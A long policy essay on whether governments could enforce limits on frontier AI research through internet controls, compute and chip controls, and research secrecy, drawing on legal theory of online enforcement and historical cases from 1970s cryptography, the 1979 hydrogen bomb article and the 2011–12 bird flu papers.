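# Whether States Can Enforce Restrictions on Advanced AI Research Through Internet Controls, and What the Historical Record Suggests

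## What a state would be restricting, and with what tools

Restrictions on advanced AI research are legal limits on how people develop, share or use the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These systems are large general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them at great expense. A government that wanted to restrict this research would have to choose what to forbid and whom to pressure. The role of internet controls depends on both choices, because a state can order a network to block a website, but much of what goes into making an AI model never passes through one.

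Politicians and researchers are already arguing over two such restrictions. One is an international ban on building models above a certain size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to make a new model. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing, though in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

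The other dispute is about Chinese models that anyone can download. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), with the House's select committee on China, warned that American firms were building these models into their products and would struggle to remove them. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reported that the administration was then weighing a rule that would make firms disclose such use, but had not yet restricted the models.

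### From an idea to a running model

A model begins with a research idea, such as a new way to arrange the calculation or select the data. Researchers normally have to train a model to find out whether the idea works. Training is the computation that produces a model. Instead of writing out the rules for a model's behavior, programmers set up a network with a vast number of adjustable values, feed it data, and let an automatic procedure adjust the values repeatedly until the output improves. The final values are the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Developers start with pre-training on very large, general collections of data, then move on to post-training, which consists of further rounds that shape the model for particular tasks or teach it to follow instructions.

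All this takes a great deal of compute, or calculation, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. One Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI work, performs a little under 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need nearly 130 years at full speed, and developers link thousands of them instead.

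That bulk attracts regulators to a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Engineers can estimate how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is not yet a model whose capabilities could be tested. American legislators already draft bills with such thresholds. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

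Anyone with a finished model's weights and suitable hardware can run it without further help from its developer. Running a model this way is called inference. A developer's decision about whether to release the weights therefore greatly affects enforcement. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while a hosted model stays on its owner's computers and customers use it over the internet.

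### Four targets

A state could aim at any of four activities along this path: publishing research, training models, distributing weights, and using hosted models.

A state could intervene as early as publication by forbidding people to publish AI methods, or go further and forbid the research itself. Scher and colleagues propose doing both for a narrow band of research. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is needed here because better methods keep lowering the compute required for a given capability. This algorithmic progress has historically cut the requirement about threefold each year. At that rate, a job that needs 9,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years, and a fixed compute threshold would allow steadily better models. Scher and colleagues also think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute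 to such research. Inspectors could interview that many people, but any one of them could leak a method.

Training is a different sort of target because it is an industrial activity that requires funding, chips, electricity and buildings for weeks or months. A ban on training would also restrict much research, since experiments in this field are training runs, though many are far too small to reach any threshold under discussion.

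The weights, by contrast, are a file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released it. A firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee considers models used this way far harder to trace than the Chinese telephone equipment that Congress earlier paid $5 billion to remove.

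Hosted models are the easiest for a government to restrict, because the owner controls the machines they run on. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No one could switch off a model that many people had already downloaded to their own computers.

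Hosting does leave one gap, which is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A customer who asks a hosted model enough questions can use the answers to build a competing model without seeing the weights. According to the House committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had gathered outputs from American models this way, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A government that restricts the use of a hosted model therefore relies on the owner to know who its customers are.

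### The tools

Internet controls are measures that states apply to networks and online intermediaries. An intermediary is a firm that others depend on to reach or share content online, such as an internet provider, an app store or a model repository (a site where developers post models for others to download).

The most familiar of these controls is blocking and filtering by internet providers. A provider can refuse to look up a site's numerical address, discard traffic bound for that address, or inspect traffic as it passes and cut connections that match a list. Because most web traffic is now encrypted, the provider can usually see which site a customer is visiting but not which page or file. It can therefore block an entire repository, but will have a hard time blocking a single model within it. The standard way around all of these blocks is a VPN, which sends a customer's traffic through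 a server elsewhere so that the provider cannot see its final destination.

A takedown order avoids the encryption problem because the state orders the intermediary that holds the material to remove a specific item. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, relies heavily on this approach. He argues that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face, the best-known repository, or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all four companies. This overstates how much people depend on those companies, since somebody who already has the weights can send them to a friend, post them on a foreign site, or run them on their own hardware. MacCarthy himself says that the real enforcement problem lies with facilities, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction.

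Governments can also shut the internet down for a city, a region or the whole country. A shutdown doesn't require a list of forbidden sites, and a VPN can't get around it because there is no connection for it to use. But a shutdown also stops banking, commerce and everything else that runs online, so a government is unlikely to maintain one for as long as a research ban would have to last.

The remaining tools are not internet controls, even when they cover things sent over the internet. An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. Cremean (2026) includes services and information in the definition, so an export control can also apply to a chatbot. The legal duty falls on the exporter, and network operators do not have to block anything.

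Criminal penalties fall directly on people and companies. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to get around its ban, and likens this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also proposes a "corporate death penalty" for firms, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Such threats work best on those who can be identified and located and have something to lose, such as the staff of a large AI company, and less well on an anonymous uploader in another country.

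A state could also control chips and data centres, the buildings that house thousands of computers. The *Summary* of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work, concedes that software is considerably harder to police than nuclear weapons. It proposes policing hardware instead, because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A state could license chip sales, register and inspect chips, or halt data centre construction, as Sanders proposed in March 2026 in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It could also restrict rented access. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, which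 the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed as the end of a long-standing loophole. Although only the connection crosses a border, such a rule belongs with the hardware controls because the duty falls on whoever rents out the computing.

Of the four targets, internet controls can affect papers, weights and access to hosted models, which all reach users through networks and intermediaries. They have little effect on training. When a company trains a model inside one data centre, the heavy traffic runs between chips over the building's own cables, so an internet provider has nothing to block. A possible exception is decentralised training, in which developers train one model on computers in many places joined by ordinary internet links, sending traffic across public networks. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into decentralised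 training because the technique threatens enforcement that relies on finding large clusters of chips.

### What would count as success

People who argue over whether a ban would "work" often have different results in mind, and four are worth distinguishing. Prevention means the banned activity does not happen. Delay means it happens later than it would have without the ban. Added burden means it happens but requires more money, skill or legal risk. Exclusion from lawful business means determined people can still carry out the activity or obtain its products, while companies, universities and public bodies that answer to courts and auditors avoid both.

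A ban can exclude AI models from lawful use even if it fails entirely to prevent bad actors from getting them. The argument over open-weight models shows how easily these two effects are confused. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers from using the models, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. He disputes how easily bad actors would get the files, but both men expect a ban to stop lawful companies from using them, which Peng considers a failure of the policy and MacCarthy considers a large part of its purpose.

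Who is right depends on what the ban is for. If the worry is that American industry will come to depend on Chinese models, exclusion is nearly all a government needs. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists one such measure among the House report's 12 recommendations, a proposal to bar those models from federal contract work. If the worry is that one superhuman system built anywhere could end in human extinction, as Scher and colleagues believe, exclusion in one country achieves very little by itself. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause without Chinese participation might leave only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That gap may have shrunk since. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee was saying that a six-month Chinese lag could no longer be assumed in cybersecurity.

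Whether a cost deters evasion depends on what the evader stands to gain. A few dollars a month for a VPN will put off a casual user but not an intelligence service. Exclusion from lawful business is probably a bigger obstacle to training a model than it sounds, because a project that needs thousands of chips also needs suppliers, bankers and a payroll, and losing lawful access to these makes it slower and more expensive. The same exclusion does little to stop one person from copying a file in an afternoon.

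To tell which of these results a ban has achieved, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, which they can't observe directly. The closest substitute is a natural experiment, in which a real event, such as a sudden ban, lets them compare affected and unaffected groups. If one country blocks a service overnight and its neighbour does not, the difference that develops between their users is an estimate of the block's effect. The estimate is good only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and only until the blocked users find a way around the block.

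## Theory of why copying and training differ as targets of a ban

Legal scholars worked out a theory of the points at which a state can control what people do on a network. They were responding to the many internet pioneers who, in the 1990s, expected geography to stop mattering online because anyone a government tried to silence could carry on from a server abroad. The theory explains fairly well what a government could do about AI models that people download, and why a government that wanted to stop the training of new ones would mostly have to use means other than internet controls.

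### Where a state can take hold

Nearly all the people and equipment that make up the internet are in some country. *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty* (Goldsmith, 1998) builds its case on this fact and distinguishes what a law covers from what the state can enforce. A state may declare a foreign website illegal, but it can punish the owner only if he has staff, property or contracts within its borders. Large firms usually do. American antitrust law, for instance, could change what English reinsurers did in London because they wanted to keep their American business. If the owner has none of these ties, the state has to act indirectly, by punishing residents who use the site or regulating the local firms that carry the traffic.

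*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by Goldsmith and Tim Wu, centres its argument on coercion of these local intermediaries, according to Movius (2007). In one of the book's cases, a French court ordered the American company Yahoo in 2000 to keep its auctions of Nazi memorabilia away from French users. Goldsmith concluded from the ruling that large sites with a presence in many countries have to obey local law. France can do nothing directly about an offshore site with no presence there, he reasoned, so it must go after French users, internet providers or financial firms instead.

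Another case was Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast whose owners called it an independent state. A company set up there to host material that other countries banned. According to *Tangled Web*, a book review, the venture failed without any government invading, because governments could pressure the intermediaries it needed to do business. A haven for training AI models would depend on even more outsiders, since it would need chips and a lot of electricity as well as an internet connection.

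Pressure on an intermediary can also affect people the state never meant to reach. When Germany threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over pornographic discussion groups, Goldsmith recounts, the company could not separate its German customers from the rest, so it cut off everyone. He expected such spillovers to shrink as firms got better at locating their customers. Firms did get better, but the June 2026 licence order still cut off all of Anthropic's customers because it applied by nationality rather than location.

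Reviewers disagreed about how much the book had settled. The legal scholar Kerr was persuaded that states can enforce law online, but thought the book too short and anecdotal to explain how regulation works in practice. Mueller (2006) accused the book of "premature triumphalism" in the subtitle of *The New Cyber-Conservatism*.

*Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) gives a more detailed account, dividing a data transfer into five stages: the source, the source's internet provider, the middle of the network where carriers exchange traffic, the recipient's provider, and the recipient. The source usually bears the clearest legal responsibility, but may be anonymous, abroad, or one of so many offenders that none of them expects a lawsuit. The source's provider is easier to find, but a customer rejected by mainstream providers can move to an obscure one, where the public can reach the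 customer's material just as easily.

Zittrain thought it more promising to target the recipient's internet provider, which the recipient's own government can regulate. Pennsylvania had recently passed a law that let its attorney general get court orders requiring providers to block sites with illegal pornography. He saw technical and constitutional weaknesses in the law, but expected a refined version to work and to spread to other kinds of content.

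Someone who downloads a model's weights passes through all five stages, so a government has five places to intervene. The same person can skip the middle three by getting the weights from a colleague on a portable drive, which doesn't involve an internet provider. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on such a drive.

How well a law can be enforced also depends heavily on who is breaking it. Swire (1998), in *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*, compared large organisations with major operations in a country to elephants, which are powerful and thick-skinned but impossible to hide, and so will probably have to comply. Mice are small, mobile actors who reopen as soon as a host throws them out. In *Elephants and mice revisited* (2005), he added that "there is rarely only one mouse", so catching one virus writer does little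 to stop viruses. A company that trains frontier models is clearly an elephant, but once its weights are public, anyone who has downloaded them could become a mouse.

A state can reduce evasion without catching every evader. Goldsmith quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's remark that a regulation "need not be absolutely effective to be sufficiently effective". If material is harder to reach, fewer people will reach it. In *Censored* (2018), a study of censorship in China, the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls this friction. The censor makes unwelcome material slower or more tiresome to get, and most people turn to something else without the state having to punish anyone.

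Friction may also be harder to escape than it looks. Goldsmith told Greg Ross of *American Scientist Online* that he doubted a new tool for getting around China's filters would defeat them, because if ordinary users could find it, so could the government. This is a good argument about services that need to attract strangers, but it is much weaker when two people who know each other want to exchange a file.

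### The arithmetic of copying and training

An invented example shows how different copying and training are as things to stop. The numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose 1,000 people hold a banned file and each independently has a 0.5% chance of passing it on. On average, only five of them would break the law. The chance that all 1,000 keep the file private is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one person passes it on is about 99.3%.

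Now suppose a secret training project needs 100 sites for 12 months, and inspectors have a 0.5% chance each month of discovering any given site. The project's chance of avoiding discovery for all 1,200 site-months is 0.995^1200, or about 0.24%. A small risk repeated about a thousand times defeats both the ban on copying and the secret project, because the state has to keep every holder from sharing the file but has to discover only one site to stop the training.

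The result depends heavily on the number of sites. A project with 10 sites has about a 55% chance (0.995^120) of staying hidden for the year, and a project with one site has a 94% chance. If better concealment cuts the monthly chance of discovery to 0.05% per site, a project with 100 sites also has about a 55% chance. Falling training costs therefore matter, because a project that needed only 10 sites instead of 100 would go from almost certain discovery to a slightly better than even chance of staying hidden.

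Stiff penalties could help the state limit copying too. If they cut each holder's chance of passing the file on to 0.05%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 people drops to 39%. But with 10,000 holders it is back to 99.3%, and a popular open-weight model can have far more.

These figures all assume that the chances are independent, which they seldom are. If the 1,000 holders work for one company behind one security system, their risks are correlated. In the extreme case, either all of them leak or none do, and the chance of a leak is only 0.5%. The risks to hidden sites can be correlated too. If all 100 sites use the same disguise, and inspectors in any month see through either all of them or none, the project has a 94% chance of lasting the year. Correlation helps whoever is trying to keep a secret, which is the state in the first example and the evader in the second.

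The training example also assumes that one discovery exposes the whole project, which is plausible if the sites share suppliers, staff and network connections that investigators can trace. If investigators can't trace those links, they would find about six of the 100 sites over the year, and the project would finish a little late on the rest. The copying example similarly assumes that one leak is enough, which is true if the recipient posts the file publicly. If the recipient keeps it private, the authorities may still be able to stop it spreading, though Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies.

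The evader in these examples also lacks government support. If a state runs the project or shelters the company that does, other governments that discover the sites would still have to stop the work by persuasion, sanctions or force, and Barnett warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force. A friendly government can likewise keep a model repository online when others want it closed. The calculation is a better guide to private evasion inside countries that enforce the ban than to a rival state that rejects it.

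### What changes once a model exists

Once a secret project finishes its training run, the model is a file, and the state faces the copying problem. Running the model also takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimates that training a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors on which developers train AI), but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training could concentrate on large data centres. To stop people from running an existing model, they would also have to find and monitor small clusters, which Barnett considers substantially harder.

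The contrast is a little less stark than it appears from those numbers, because a few GPUs can run only a few copies. A company serving millions of customers needs far more GPUs, so it remains easy to find. Developers can also make some models more capable by running them for longer on each problem. Barnett notes that if a model became dangerous only with very long runs, the work might still need large clusters that inspectors were already watching. Inspectors are not watching a small group that needs just one copy for its own use.

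Barnett argues that if a government tried to undo its mistake by ordering the developer to delete the model, the developer could obey and still be unable to prove it, and calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and the developer saves more copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded every copy, someone could have extracted the weights by measuring physical traces that the hardware gives off as it runs, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

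Rival states therefore cannot reassure each other about a dangerous model in the way they could about chips, because an inspector can confirm that processors have no power but not that every copy of a file has been deleted. If this is right, a government should act before a model is trained, since waiting to see what the model can do may mean missing the best opportunity.

That conclusion applies only to models so dangerous that a single surviving copy matters. A state that just wants to keep a model out of mass or commercial use can tolerate some hidden copies.

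### Four expectations

People who have considered how a ban would work disagree about what to expect, and historical evidence can test at least part of each side's view.

The most pessimistic view is that states cannot enforce bans on software. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think that too many people already know how to build it and that the cost keeps falling, so they would rather make society better at withstanding misuse.

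Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that one country acting alone is unlikely to contain downloadable models, because they are so easy to copy across borders. He also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people towards tools that nobody can audit. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is weak evidence about a legal ban, since it counts suspicions and concerns workplace rules. Gomes still favours enforcement, but wants to move it into the hardware, with chips that can report what they are running.

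Goldsmith and Lessig expect far more from imperfect controls and think friction is often enough. If they are right, blocking a service should cause a large and lasting fall in its use even where VPNs are cheap. Researchers have since tested this prediction in the field. Goldsmith wrote that how much friction is enough depends on what a society is willing to accept and on technical questions unresolved at the time.

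His examples included gambling, pornography and fraud, where the harm grows roughly with the number of people involved and a state can tolerate some evasion. The argument also applies to AI models whose harm grows with use, but not to a model with which one person could do catastrophic damage, because friction mainly deters people who don't much mind giving up.

Researchers at MIRI would rely on hardware controls and leave most of the internet alone. Barnett's plan, which builds on their draft treaty, would gather AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using today's models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Governments would keep chips in a few places by limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards renting computing power over the internet.

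Even this plan extends beyond hardware. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic patterns that reveal decentralised training, although he admits that a competent adversary might disguise them. Governments would also restrict some AI research, as in the draft treaty, because control over computing would probably fail if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

Other states may also get around the controls by building their own alternatives. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) identifies six strategies that governments use when someone else controls a point in the internet's infrastructure, including creating smaller nodes of their own. A country that cannot buy advanced chips has the same reason to make them, so a control that works well at first may motivate its targets to end their dependence on foreign chips.

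The last expectation is that a state could enforce a ban, but only with surveillance that takes away too much liberty. In the copying example, a government that does not know which five people in a thousand would pass on a file has to watch all thousand to stop them, even though nearly all of the thousand are obeying the law.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it against chemical weapons. They see no reason why banning one more technology would lead to totalitarianism, since nuclear arms treaties did not. Their proposed treaties would forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence.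 They don't think the bar for state intervention should be low, but they believe superintelligence easily clears it.

Their practical argument is that cutting-edge AI currently takes a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would not need to intrude on ordinary people's lives. This is a strong answer for training, but it does not cover a dangerous model that has already leaked. According to Barnett, such a leak would force governments to monitor even small clusters.

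Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if governments allow chips and algorithms to keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years. To remain as unintrusive as they promise, a ban would therefore also have to hold back research by restricting what scientists may study and tell one another.

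## Case histories of restricting research itself

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such limits work only if governments can stop scientists from sharing their findings. Governments have tried this before, and three attempts are well documented: over cryptography from 1977, the hydrogen bomb in 1979 and bird flu in 2011–12. In each case officials wanted to suppress knowledge, whereas American export controls on encryption software, which lasted much longer, mainly affected products.

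### Cryptography and the NSA

Until the mid-1970s the US government had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) found in an internal NSA history that the agency considered the technique classified, though it accepted that the two men had never seen secret material.

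In July 1977 a professional society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, received a letter warning that its cryptography papers might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but was later found to work for the NSA. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman, a cryptographer there, that publication was legal and that the university would defend him, but that he could be jailed if he lost. The papers were presented on schedule at the society's symposium that October, though on the lawyer's advice Hellman spoke in place of his graduate students while they stood on the stage.

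Secrecy orders had more legal force. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in April 1978 for an encryption device. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison for violating the order, which gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew it in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print.

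Inman personally approved another order, on a cheap voice scrambler designed by a group under Carl Nicolai. Some of his technical staff objected. One official thought so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door", according to a declassified NSA history quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the inventors made no progress with officials and took their story to the journal *Science*, which reported it on 8 September 1978. The government lifted the order in October, at most about six months after imposing it.

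The Act also has a large gap, since it covers only people who apply for a patent. Inman said a secrecy order would not have come up if Davida had published in a journal. He wanted a broader power like the one the government had over atomic secrets, but the NSA's own history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". Hellman doubted that such a law would have worked anyway, because researchers would give a hundred talks before they submitted a paper.

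The NSA settled for voluntary review. A study group of academics, with the agency's general counsel as a member, rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a five-member committee but did not have to follow its decision. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and that it resolved both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

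This case is the best evidence that scientists will cooperate with voluntary censorship, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency also understood the subject well enough to be selective. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme "fell apart" after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

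The NSA had more success with technical standards. Banks and other businesses came to use a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard widely. The NSA pressed IBM to shorten the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. The agency also reviewed grant proposals, but it approved one from the MIT researcher Ron Rivest, who later used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most influential published ciphers. According to the NSA history, the wording of his proposal was too general for reviewers to spot the threat.

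Inman later thought the damage had been smaller than he had feared, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. A government restricting AI research could not count on such a delay, because a company that reads about a cheaper way to train models can try it on its next model.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government had a much stronger law for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without classified documents. Officials call such information "born classified". In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin that planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works.

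According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979, which the magazine obeyed while fighting the case. In September, a newspaper that was not part of the case printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described similar material. Once the information was public, the government dropped the suit, and the magazine published its article that autumn after a delay of more than six months.

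The lawsuit may have made the article more useful to a foreign weapons programme. Government experts normally refuse to confirm or deny published accounts of bomb design, so a reader could not otherwise have been sure that Morland was right. But to win the injunction, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon.

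The Department of Energy told Congress that the Act had worked because courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that it "didn't suppress the information". If the aim was secrecy, McCloskey had the better argument. But the magazine paid about $250,000 in legal costs, which might discourage a smaller publisher. McCloskey also suggested that the threat of prosecution was a stronger weapon than the law itself, and a department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true". No higher court ruled on the injunction.

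### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. That December a US government advisory panel on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The panel could not enforce its recommendation, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full versions only to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and they eventually extended the pause to about a year.

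Officials never found a practical way to share the details selectively. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and in March the American panel reversed itself after seeing revised papers and new information about the risks and benefits. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, four to six months after the panel's original advice. The main compulsory step was the Dutch government's requirement that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised manuscript abroad. He objected, but applied for the licence and received it.

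This restriction ended because officials changed their minds, not because someone leaked the details, as in the hydrogen bomb case. Voluntary restraint lasted as long as officials wanted it because only two papers and two journals were involved, and the authors depended on public funding. It might not have lasted if officials had asked for years instead of months.

### Why nuclear secrets kept better

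Some nuclear secrets have lasted far longer. In 1979 officials reviewed 25 sealed patent applications from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and decided to keep them all secret. The conditions that protected such information apply only partly to AI.

Someone who steals a nuclear bomb design still has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and made in plants that are hard to hide. AI researchers need chips, but often not many. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers found about half of the innovations behind two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them at that scale takes more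 chips. A shortage of chips therefore hinders people more in confirming and using an idea than in coming up with it.

Restrictions also work better when officials can tell which facts are dangerous, which was difficult even in nuclear physics. The first draft of the 1946 atomic energy bill separated basic science from technical know-how, but Congress abandoned the distinction and made the whole subject secret unless officials cleared it. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because the same improvement in training might help both a medical system and a general-purpose one. Scher adds that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect.

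The number of experts matters too. Barely 20 officials had formal access to everything in the Manhattan Project, though far more people worked on parts of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Fischer, Leung and colleagues thought the field was too large for voluntary review like the NSA's, except in narrow subfields, and expected few researchers to take part. That may be too pessimistic about the leading companies, which already keep valuable methods from competitors. Scher thinks that if these companies prevented leaks, outsiders would have to rely on open research that is perhaps several months behind.

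Even in the nuclear case, secrecy alerted a rival to the research. American physicists agreed in 1940 to stop publishing work that might help Germany. Two years later, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading physicists had stopped publishing in the journals, concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, although spies also helped. A Senate report had warned in 1946 that secrecy would give only "a certain temporary protection", because other countries could discover the same facts of nature.

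### A treaty against some AI research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that moves materially closer to superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. That covers better ways to train general-purpose models, decentralised training, and improvements in AI chips or how companies make them. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. An international body would decide whether governments must monitor or forbid each type of restricted research.

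The draft would bar governments from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing the forbidden work, or helping others to do it. The list is long because a company in one country could hire a researcher in a second who runs experiments on chips in a third, and each government would be responsible for its part.

Each country would also need an agency to set penalties, keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to being restricted, and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues also propose incentives, citing a centre that opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

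In his later paper, Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising for finding secret projects. He also proposes that inspectors examine the code for large training runs on monitored chips. A group might discover a new method on a small hidden cluster, but it could not use the method on a monitored one without showing it to the inspectors.

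Criminal penalties alone might prevent much frontier research. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. At the historical threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability halves in under eight months. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would stretch this to roughly six years. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold.

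Barnett identifies several ways such a system could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and stopping them from leaving would restrict them far more than interviewing them would. States could also run secret programmes at military sites closed to inspectors, and a state without such a programme would have trouble proving that it had none. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country may not refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

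A secret programme would still have to recruit, and Barnett thinks others might notice if top researchers disappeared into it, much as Flyorov noticed the missing physicists. This would no longer help if AI systems could do the research, since nobody can interview them or track their careers. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans were still important to AI research but that this was likely to change substantially within several years. A secret project might then need only chips and a capable model. Inspectors could screen what people ask models to do, which Scher thinks would raise fewer legal objections than watching scientists. But screening would work only on chips the inspectors knew about.

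### Removing papers from the internet

AI researchers usually post their papers online as preprints, before peer review. A government could order the sites that host preprints to delete a forbidden paper and make internet providers block foreign copies, but by then the specialists most able to use the method might already have read it. They would not need the file, because a paper's central idea may fit into a short conversation or a page of code. A model's weights are much harder to pass on that way.

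Deleting a paper also reveals that officials think it matters, as Brown's statement did for Morland's article. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told Congress that the government could not take published material and have it "rebottled as a secret". The Department of Energy had tried something similar when it kept two letters about the *Progressive* case classified after national publications had printed them in full.

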